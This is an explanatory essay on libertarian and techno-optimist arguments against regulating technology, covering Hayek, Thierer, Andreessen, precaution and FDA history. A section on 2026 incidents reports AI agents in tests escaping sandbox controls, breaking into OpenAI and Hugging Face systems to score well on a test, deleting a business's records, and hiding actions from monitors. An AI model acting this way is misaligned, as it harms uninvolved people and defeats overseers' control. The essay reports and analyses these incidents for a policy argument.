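# Libertarian and Techno-Optimist Arguments on Government and Transformative Technology

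## Who makes the case against regulating new technology, and what do they claim?

Governments license new technologies, test them, set standards for them and sometimes ban them. Since the middle of the twentieth century, a loose school of economists, philosophers, journalists and investors, most of them American, has argued that much of this does more harm than good. They say regulation slows inventions that would have made people richer and healthier, protects established firms from new competitors, and concentrates power among officials. They first argued about economic planning, then about nuclear power and the internet, and since about 2023 mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Their opponents on AI think advanced systems could do damage that no market or court could repair. The dispute does not follow party lines, and people on opposite sides often agree about nearly everything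 else the state does.

### Four labels

A libertarian holds that individual liberty and property come first and that state coercion needs special justification. The best-known version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, is the minimal state of Robert Nozick and Ayn Rand, which may run only police, courts and an army. A classical liberal is equally confident in markets and suspicious of officials, but accepts a limited state that supplies public goods and perhaps some tax-funded welfare. The border between the two is vague, and the speaker's biography in Stanford's *Virginia Postrel* (2007) describes the journalist Virginia Postrel as "broadly libertarian, or classical liberal". The economist Friedrich Hayek usually counts as a classical liberal because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, he argued from economics and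 law, while libertarians tend to start from natural rights.

Someone who starts from rights thinks it is wrong to forbid a willing patient to buy an untested drug, even if the rule saves lives. But a person who starts from consequences has to look at what the rule has done, and might come to support it. Most writers on technology in this tradition argue from consequences, at least in public, so evidence can count against their claims.

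A techno-optimist holds that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that society should speed it up. This view leaves open what the state may do. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls it "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", with adherents on the left and on the right. Many people are libertarians or techno-optimists but not both. Nozick's libertarian theory would protect a community that wanted no modern machines at all. James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, tells Andreessen that he has found nothing in the manifesto to disagree with, but his own politics are conservative, as the title of his book, *The Conservative Futurist*, indicates. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, opposes almost all AI regulation as a "classical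 liberal" who is also too conservative to trust libertarian schemes for remaking the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants faster progress but would put protective technologies first, a programme he calls defensive acceleration. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is both a libertarian and a techno-optimist.

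Safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and therefore needs binding safeguards, but their demands vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the danger for more than twenty years, is at the far end. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large new training runs (the computations that produce a new AI model), with no exception for governments or armies. Many others would settle for rules on testing and disclosure.

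### From Hayek to effective accelerationism

The oldest argument is about knowledge. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use facts that no single person knows in full, such as which machine is idle, which ship has room in its hold, and whose skills are going to waste. Statistics cannot convey such facts to a central board, because compiling them means discarding differences of place and quality that may matter to the decision. Prices convey the necessary information better. If a source of tin fails or somebody finds a profitable new use for it, the price rises, and users all over the world economise or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know what happened. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the "man on the spot".

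The essay can prove only a limited amount about regulation because Hayek was attacking central direction of a whole economy, which is a far larger job than setting a safety limit for one product. He also granted that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to handle scientific knowledge, though he added that choosing them is itself a problem. Experts seem suited to judging whether a new drug damages the liver, but what the drug is worth to a particular patient seems like a question for "the man on the spot".

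The economist Julian Simon argued that people are "the ultimate resource" because more people produce more ideas, and ideas help overcome shortages. From the late 1980s, the philosopher Max More and the Extropians, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of the human body, combined Simon's optimism with Hayek's preference for order that nobody designs. They opposed efforts to hold technology back.

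Virginia Postrel (1998) gave the position a political vocabulary in *The Future & Its Enemies*. She argued that the important political division was increasingly between "dynamism" and "stasis" rather than between left and right. Dynamists accept open-ended trial and error, while stasists want change only with permission from a central authority. Stasists include both people who prefer a pre-industrial past and technocrats who would engineer the future, which is how the right-wing populist Pat Buchanan and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader came to oppose international trade together. Postrel's dynamism includes law. She wants creativity and enterprise to operate "under predictable rules", but objects to people who prescribe the outcome.

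In 1997 a Democratic administration adopted a policy that dynamists still treat as their model. The Clinton White House said in its framework for electronic commerce that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid "undue restrictions" on online trade, and that any law should be predictable, minimal and simple. Part of its reasoning was close to Hayek's, in that it thought business and technology moved so fast that rules would probably be out of date by the time a government enacted them. Bill Clinton directed the heads of federal departments and agencies to follow these principles (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

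The framework is weaker evidence for doing without government than its admirers sometimes suggest. The Clinton White House acknowledged that public money had helped build the early internet. It wanted the state to protect intellectual property, ensure competition and prevent fraud, and it thought electronic payments might one day need government action to protect consumers. It objected to treating the internet as a regulated industry, with licences and controlled rates, as governments had long treated telephones and broadcasting.

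Thierer turned that policy into a general doctrine in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try new products without prior approval, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he contrasts this with a "mother, may I" approach, which he blames for regulating nuclear power out of existence. He allows an exception for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". This standard is demanding because a danger can be catastrophic and irreversible without being immediate or highly probable, and most of the dangers that worry safety advocates are of that kind.

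Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the youngest branch. Its earliest known trace is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users, one of whom, "Based Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a charitable movement whose members did much to spread worry about AI. Verdon and his allies start from a theory that life arises because it helps to increase entropy, and they infer that civilisation ought to spread through the universe and use ever more energy. They want advanced AI to be built without restriction, many AI systems to compete in the market, and the state to stay out. They generally think the risk of extinction is negligible, and add that decentralised markets would handle it better than regulators if it were real. Inferring what people should want from what physics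 does is a very large step. The policy does not depend on that inference, and Andreessen supports the same policy without it.

### What Andreessen's manifesto claims

Andreessen posted his manifesto on 16 October 2023. It consists of short declarations, most of which begin "We believe". Instead of notes, it lists 56 "patron saints", including Hayek, Simon, Postrel and Based Beff Jezos.

Andreessen argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he says, only technology can keep growth going, and a society without growth ends up fighting over what it has. He thinks free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy, partly because, as Hayek argued, central planners can't gather all the knowledge they would need, and partly because sellers who fail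 their customers must learn or go out of business. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he says inventors keep about 2 percent of the value they create and the rest goes to society. He argues that technology raises wages by raising what each worker can produce, and that work will not run out because human wants have no end. He also claims that cheap intelligence and cheap energy would each help produce more of the other and push most prices towards zero, and that the Earth could easily hold 50 billion people.

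Andreessen's politics are less libertarian than his tone. He sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, though he rejects a universal basic income. He says markets pay for good things such as basic research and national defence, and he wants America and its allies to be strong. He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and lists statism, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and regulatory capture (the use of regulation to serve the regulated firms) among them. He criticizes the precautionary principle most strongly. This is a family of rules under which uncertain evidence of serious harm can justify restricting an activity. He also describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "existential risk".

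Much of the case against caution rests on Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". If that is true, people can repair every mistake later and caution only causes delay. He supports the claim with past successes such as vaccines and electric light, but solving many problems does not show that technology can solve all of them. The Nordhaus figure is also incomplete, since it describes how the inventor and everyone else share the gains from an invention but leaves out harm to bystanders. People can share Andreessen's optimism without accepting his whole argument. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of the manifesto's 108 or so statements, but he would not follow Andreessen in accelerating AI regardless of the risk to human survival.

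### Permission beforehand, payment afterwards

A state can require prior approval, where the maker needs permission to build or sell a product, or it can rely on liability, where the maker needs no permission but must pay for the harm the product causes. In the United States, for example, a company may not market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. A firm can sell a new design of stepladder without a regulator's approval, but if a rung snaps because the design was bad, a customer who falls can sue. Many rules, such as product standards and duties to disclose, lie between these two approaches.

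Liability suits libertarians because even Nozick's minimal state has courts, and making wrongdoers compensate their victims corrects a wrong. A regulator that approves products in advance may be too cautious and keep good ones from people who never learn what they missed. A court acts only after the injury, and it can compensate the victim only if the victim can show who caused the injury and the defendant has the money. Permissionless innovation therefore depends on liability or a substitute for it. The Clinton White House had already noticed that inconsistent state and national laws left online firms unsure what they might owe, and it wanted clearer rules.

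### Five claims, and the answer to them

The case against regulating new technology comes down to five claims.

1. Regulators lack the knowledge. Makers and users hold the facts that matter, and those facts change faster than rules do.
2. Delay costs lives. Everyone sees the victims of a bad product, while nobody can point to the people whom a delayed product would have saved. Pethokoukis drew this argument from Andreessen, who credits it to the French economist Frédéric Bastiat and applies it to AI.
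3. Rules favour incumbents. A large company can carry costs that would sink a small one, and Thierer, in the R Street Institute interview, repeats the charge that AI companies want the law to dig a "regulatory moat" around their castle.
4. State power over technology is itself dangerous. A writer at Econlib (2016) found it plausible that AIs would turn out dangerous, "though only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose".
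5. Rivals abroad will not wait. Liberal democracies that fall behind in technology, Andreessen warns, lose to autocracies.

A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others. Fear of state power would be a reason to oppose regulation even if regulators were wise and quick. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument about competition with foreign rivals, because a government that tries to win a technological race usually takes on more power to do it.

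Safety advocates disagree about a great deal, but they share an answer with three parts. First, the harm from advanced AI may fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the price that buyer and seller agree on leaves it out. Second, the harm may be very large. An engineered pathogen could do more damage than any firm could pay for, and a company that would be bankrupt either way has little financial reason to care how large the damage is. Third, the harm may be irreversible. Trial and error only works if people survive their errors and can learn from them, which they could not do after an extinction.

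Several safety advocates are libertarian on most other questions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Who is advocating for regulations?* treats libertarians who favour AI regulation for fear of extinction as a recognisable group, and complains that critics keep telling them regulation will centralise power. Many of them already believe that centralised power tends to do harm, so the warning does not address their reason for supporting AI regulation. Yudkowsky has written that there is good reason to be allergic to people who go around saying that technology has risks as well as benefits. Sympathy for libertarian concerns extends beyond libertarians. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025) says she read Postrel's book on Thierer's recommendation and found that it explained the AI disputes of 2023 and 2024 surprisingly well. In a passage that appears in *Notes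 on dynamism, power, and virtue*, she grants that an AI catastrophe could be "game over for dynamism", but adds that preventing one by "massively concentrating power" would also be a failure.

Libertarians can support restraining AI without giving up their principles. Self-ownership, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, includes a right to restrain someone who is about to violate one's rights and a right to compensation afterwards. If training a powerful AI endangers everybody's life without their consent, then the developer is the aggressor and stopping the work is defence. But the same reasoning could rule out every car and chimney, since each puts a little risk on strangers. Libertarian philosophers such as Eric Mack reply that a sensible theory of rights leaves people some "elbow room" for minor infringements. How much room an AI developer should get depends on how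 large the risk is, and libertarians who agree on every principle can still disagree about that.

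## Should a new technology need permission before its effects are known?

Nobody knows how large a new technology's risks are. Some people conclude that its maker should wait for permission until the risks are known, while others think the maker should go ahead because that is how people learn what the risks are.

### The case for trying first

Advocates of permissionless innovation argue that knowledge of what a new product is good for, and how it goes wrong, is scattered among the people who make and use it, and that they learn most of it by trying the product. Requiring approval first, they argue, prevents many of those trials. They conclude that a society that lets people try things and corrects the errors afterwards will be safer in the long run than one that tries to prevent errors in advance.

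The claim about scattered knowledge comes from Hayek, who was writing about central planners. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies it to legislatures and agencies. He argues that they can't collect the local, changing facts that a detailed rule requires, and that with a fast-moving technology they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Specialists' forecasts don't help much either. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe forecasts that underestimated solar power for more than a decade while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year. Rules based on bad forecasts also tend to stay in force. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that officials had never updated 68 percent of US federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. Some of those rules may have been right the first time, so the survey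 is better evidence that agencies seldom revise their rules than that most of the rules are obsolete.

In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people have to search for safety because they do not know in advance where to find it. He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing a danger, from resilience, which means coping with and recovering from dangers that nobody predicted. Trial and error exposes people to many small dangers, and by dealing with these they learn to avoid or withstand large ones. People who insist on trial without error avoid the injuries but also miss these lessons. Wildavsky added that safety and danger often come from the same thing. A vaccine that protects most patients may hurt a few, and banning it to spare those few exposes the rest to the disease. He also thought that rich societies survive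 disasters better than poor ones, so slower growth also reduces safety.

Wildavsky thought anticipation made sense where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, and he preferred resilience where they are very uncertain. That advice is poorly suited to dangers that are both hard to predict and too large to recover from. Most of the later argument about AI concerns dangers that people describe that way.

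Thierer turned these ideas into a policy for AI in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft chapter. Firms get better at making a product by making it, and he argues that precautionary rules cut this learning short. He adds that such rules can target imaginary harms and miss real ones, since some faults appear only in use. He would therefore allow innovation unless critics prove their case against it with an analysis that counts the benefits lost by restricting it. For harms that occur, he relies on lawsuits, product recalls, consumer protection law and "soft law" (standards and codes of practice that courts don't enforce directly).

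The weakest of the four steps is the claim that prior approval prevents trials. Sometimes it does, but American drug law requires a company to test a medicine on volunteers before selling it to millions of patients. Thierer mentions hybrids between his "red light" and "green light", but he builds the argument on the two extremes. In practice people disagree about who should run the first trials, how many people the trials should expose, and who decides whether they have gone well. An approval system can get these things wrong, and many people can die as a result, but judging whether a particular system does so requires evidence about that system.

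Thierer words his exception for grave harms in two ways, which could change what it covers. In the R Street Institute interview, his list of conditions ends with "and", so a harm must meet all of them. A very similar list in the 2022 draft ends with "or", which suggests that any one condition is enough and that an irreversible catastrophe with a low probability would qualify. He puts autonomous weapons under the exception, accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technology, and thinks some police uses of profiling software may already meet the test. In Technology Liberation Front (2020), he had conceded that binding law will be necessary where the scope, severity and probability of an existential threat are all present. Thierer and the safety advocates therefore agree that some technologies need permission, but disagree about whether the most capable AI models are among them. In R Street Institute's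 *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses, but thinks a pause in development is largely futile because many nations would not agree to it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty for both camps in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but do not know which changes it needs. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, so it could hardly have made rules about suburbs or smog.

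This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. An official who approves a technology early must judge effects that have not happened yet, while a legislature that waits for harm must confront everyone who has come to depend on the product. Leaded petrol shows how long it can take to act after waiting. American companies began selling it in 1923, and public health scientists warned about lead poisoning within two years. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s and finished banning it for road vehicles in 1996. Early official review had done no better, since a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban in 1926.

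Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and designs that stay easy to change, to keep alternatives available, and to watch for errors so that they could act on them quickly. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Wildavsky could have agreed with much of this. But markets don't reliably produce technologies that are easy to change, because a firm often profits when its customers can't leave. Anyone who relies on later correction therefore has a reason to care early on whether correction will still be possible.

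### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has several versions that require very different things, though critics often speak of it as if there were only one. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the declaration, where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. They can still decide that a measure costs too much for the good it would do.

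The Wingspread Statement, drawn up by scientists, lawyers and campaigners in Wisconsin in January 1998, is a strong form of the precautionary principle. It covers any activity that raises threats of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious. It calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, without requiring that they be cost-effective, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Thierer quotes the demand for precautionary measures as the classic formulation, and says that almost all versions treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". That is a fair description of Wingspread but not of Rio. A safety advocate who wants companies to test their largest AI models, because the possible damage is irreversible and the tests are cheap by comparison, is asking for no more than the Rio principle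 applied to AI.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, made the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Closing nuclear plants may lead a country to burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. Delaying a medicine leaves patients with the disease. Regulation can also do harm, so if a possible harm is enough to require precaution, regulation requires it too. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they attend to one vivid risk at a time, mind losses more than forgone gains, and assume that nature is benign.

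A defender of Wingspread can reply that the burden of proof falls only on new activities, so keeping things as they are is always permitted. This saves the principle from contradiction, but only by counting a death from a new cure as worse than a death from the old disease. Some moral theories support that difference because they hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Libertarian theories of rights are among them, which is awkward for libertarians who argue against precaution by citing the unseen victims of delay.

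Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes rather than abandoning precaution. Where experts can estimate probabilities, a government should weigh the expected harm of a disaster, including its indirect effects, even if the disaster is unlikely. Where nobody can assign probabilities and the worst outcome is grave enough, the government may follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that one policy leads to either great wealth or ruin, and another to either a modest gain or a modest loss. A government following maximin would choose the second policy regardless of how likely ruin is. Sunstein added that a government must count the costs of the precaution and check that the precaution would not itself cause a catastrophe. Where harm would be irreversible, he also thought it worth paying something to keep options open while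 people learn more.

This is a much better rule than Wingspread, but maximin leaves open the hard question of which imaginable disasters a government should take seriously. Nearly every activity could conceivably lead to disaster, and if every such possibility counts, the narrow principle becomes as paralysing as the broad one.

### Errors that nobody can take back

The case for allowing new technology without prior permission depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it. Suppose a company releases a budgeting app that adds up some accounts wrongly. Customers notice, complain and leave. The company fixes the fault in the next update and perhaps refunds a few fees, and its competitors learn to check their own apps for similar errors. Requiring a licence for such an app would waste a great deal of effort to prevent a small and temporary harm.

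Suppose someone uses an AI model to help design a virus that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. The victims did not buy or use the model, and no defendant could pay for their losses. The virus also copies itself, so its maker could not recall it even if they wanted to. Trial and error works only if people survive the error and notice it. Wildavsky's argument already requires survival, because small dangers teach people to handle large ones only while the dangers stay small. The need to notice the error is easier to forget. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes it in, and until then an employer who watches for trouble sees healthy workers.

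An article in the online magazine Persuasion gives the optimist's answer to the virus example. It concedes that AI could help people design deadly viruses, but argues that the same systems could help them design vaccines, perhaps even a universal one, and that banning the systems would forfeit those vaccines. This is a good argument against banning all advanced AI. It is a weaker argument that people could correct the error in time, because a defence has to arrive before most of the damage is done. In January 2020 scientists at the American company Moderna designed a vaccine against the new coronavirus within days of seeing its genetic sequence, but Western regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until December, when the disease had already killed more than a million people. Techno-optimists can fairly say that bolder trials might have saved months, but defenders would still have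 to wait for factories to make the doses and nurses to give them, and an attacker would not.

Thierer says that the vast majority of AI products are nothing like a grenade or a time bomb, and most safety advocates would agree. But a single general-purpose model can be used to build both a budgeting app and a weapon. A law regulating uses could allow the app and forbid the weapon, but it would not deter someone who means to commit mass murder, so safety advocates want safeguards in the model itself. How reversible a mistake is also depends on how the company releases its model. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve every copy once it has published the model's files.

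### The safe uncertainty fallacy

A well-known exchange in March 2023 concerned whether AI belongs with the app or with the virus. Tyler Cowen, a George Mason University economist who favors markets and growth, wrote an essay on his blog that The Free Press later reprinted. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) argues that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects either. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He especially distrusts gloomy scenarios because it is easier to describe how things fall apart than how they hold together, so people who reason about the distant future for long enough tend to argue themselves into despair.

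Cowen thinks that Americans' decades of unusual physical safety and slow technological change are about to end, whatever they decide about AI. When asked why anyone should board a plane with no idea whether it can land, he therefore replies that everyone is leaving the ground anyway. Because he sees no "ongoing stasis" option, he would rather get the benefits of more intelligence, keep the American lead over China, and "take the plunge". He also supports work on making AI safe, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

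Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to infer from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. That is about as uncertain as a situation can be, and few people would find it reassuring. He then tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work.

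- Perhaps humanity's past survival shows that the risk is low. Alexander answers that the result depends on which past events one counts. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming have killed everybody zero times. But on his count about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent successor, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor.
- Perhaps extinction is just one scenario among a hundred, and so has a probability of 1 percent. In that case, Alexander says, anyone could make the starship safer by thinking of more things that it might do.
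- Perhaps people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the coronavirus spreading between humans, when nobody had yet looked.

Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent, and complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" avoided naming any number.

Alexander is right that ignorance about an outcome is not evidence that the outcome will be good. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* argues similarly that if everyone took radical uncertainty seriously, the pessimists would become more hopeful and the optimists more worried. Cowen also applies this uncertainty selectively. He says that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, but he also predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and that AI may prolong American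 dominance.

Cowen could defend those predictions by pointing out that past technologies have mostly turned out well. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* uses some arithmetic to explain the limits of such a record. Humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1 in 500 chance of ending the species each century, the probability of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, or less than 2 percent, so the natural risk is probably lower. But this record contains almost no experience of technologies that could kill everybody, the first of which was the atomic bomb. It also could not contain an invention that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to keep the record.

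Alexander objects to counting scenarios because the answer depends on how one divides them up, but his own rule for total uncertainty also has this defect. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Suppose exactly one of three statements must be true: AI will make life much better, it will make life much worse, or it will do neither. A person who knows nothing would have to give each of them 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent. So Alexander's 33 percent must rest on specific arguments about AI. He says that he has thought about the question a lot, but the post does not contain those arguments.

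The post also leaves unanswered Cowen's claim about stasis, which is the stronger part of his essay. If every path is dangerous, showing that one is dangerous does not settle which to take. But even if standing still is not safe, some speeds may be better than others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went on to work on AI safety at OpenAI, made roughly this reply in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He compares the two camps to the people who wanted "lockdown forever" during the pandemic and those who wanted to let the virus spread unchecked. He proposes instead a crash programme of research on controlling AI, modelled on the one that produced the vaccines.

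The two sides then argued about what would count as a good case for worry. In May, Cowen (2023) argued in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* that the worriers needed a more convincing argument and were too ready to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. Marginal Revolution (2023) had already published a response from Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI. Ngo agreed that his colleagues should have tried harder to set out their reasoning in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would shed much light. He wanted to establish the danger as a credible scientific hypothesis that deserved investigation. This modest standard partly answers the question of which disasters a precautionary rule should cover, and it would justify tests and research well before it justified a ban. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, which compares several of these writers, concludes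 that they disagree most about how much anyone can predict. There was little experience in 2023 to settle that question.

### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, AI agents (models that take actions on computers by themselves) got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to do this, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI called the actions a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper's summit that the agents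 had gone to steal information that would help them do well.

The damage was limited. The intruders exposed some private data and credentials, but OpenAI said they did not affect customer data or interrupt any service, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Hugging Face itself caught and contained the attack, and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

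OpenAI's rival Anthropic had the same problem. Between July and September it disclosed four incidents from tests it had mistakenly connected to the real internet. Hindustan Times describes a model that read a stranger's personal information, one that deleted a real business's records, one that broke into unrelated accounts before backing off, and one that published a harmful program that real computers then installed. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a British government safety evaluation found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions online.

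OpenAI paused some of its training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 18 August 2026) and strengthened its controls. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September a research model in training found a gap in the new barriers and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models. It had also just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, apparently without revealing anything secret. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. President Trump, asked about AI the same week, said that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes".

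OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred, after it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their enclosures and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

A follower of Wildavsky can call all this a success for trial and error. The errors were small, the victims recovered, and the company learned from them without a statute. In July OpenAI took days to notice the trouble. In September its monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). A regulator who had written rules for such tests in 2024 might well have required the wrong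 precautions.

Other details fit that account badly. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the July attack had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In September, the alarm was quick, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

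The incidents also weaken a sceptical argument from 2023. In Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), a contribution to the Cowen debate, a blogger imagined a graph of how clever computers have become against how much trouble they make by themselves. The blogger thought the line had stayed flat, and asked why there had been no sign of resistance so far if cleverness were dangerous. The line is no longer flat, but the July agents seem to have been trying to get a good result on a test, and neither company's incidents amount to evidence that a model wanted power for itself.

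How reassuring the limited damage is depends on why it was limited. This was partly due to Hugging Face's defences, but also to what the agents were after and what they were able to do, and OpenAI's precautions had little to do with the agents' aims or abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet", with losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He was an interested party, since he was arguing for the whole industry to slow down, and by December 2026 it was too early to check his forecast. Still, the optimistic reading has to assume that companies will get better at containing their models at least as fast as the models get better at escaping. The September incident is some evidence against that assumption, since the new controls failed within weeks.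 Exame reports that OpenAI itself admits future models may find other gaps.

The companies learned from these errors because the errors were survivable, but the record gives no reason to expect that the next error will be the same size. The record supports Collingridge's advice to limit the harm from mistakes, which here means slowing or stopping when the controls fail, more than it supports either a general ban or Cowen's call to take the plunge.

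The July attack also complicates the usual proposal for prior approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before a model's deployment, according to notes relayed in Zvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. The leaders of Finland and Norway called in September for a legal bar on selling systems that fail such tests. But the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had never sold, and it did its damage during a test, so a licence to sell would have come too late to prevent it. A rule that covered such cases would have to govern what companies do inside their own laboratories. Officials know much less about that work than the engineers do, and in this case even the engineers missed the warning signs.

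## What has drug regulation cost and saved?

Critics of prior approval cite medicines more often than any other product, and they have unusually good evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became much stricter in the 1960s and much faster in the 1990s, so economists can compare outcomes before and after each change.

### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by approving a drug that harms patients or does nothing for them, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, and with a given amount of evidence, making one rarer usually makes the other more common. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* gives the example of faster approvals that cause hundreds of extra deaths but save thousands of lives. Patients as a group would be better off, but a critic who counted only the deaths from approved drugs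 would call the change a disaster.

Andreessen invokes the unseen victims of delay in his case for AI. Such victims are especially easy to miss in medicine, because a patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval seems to have died of the disease. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, says such patients lie in an "invisible graveyard". Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, uses the phrase for the hidden harm done by the caution that protects the FDA from scandal. Scott Alexander makes a similar point, without accusing the agency's staff of stupidity, in a passage included in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*. He says the public will demand that officials be punished if a bad drug gets through, but nobody will complain about a treatment that never arrived, so officials are doing their best with the job the public has given them.

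This is a good reason to suspect that a drug regulator will be too cautious. It doesn't show by how much, because counting the people in the invisible graveyard requires estimating what the missing drugs would have done.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Supporters of drug regulation usually begin with thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere from the late 1950s. Thousands of women who took it while pregnant gave birth to children with severe deformities. The FDA kept it off the American market. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, points out that the agency did this under the law it already had, which required a company to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. The FDA then had at most 180 days to object. Some American doctors had received thalidomide anyway, for experiments that the law barely regulated.

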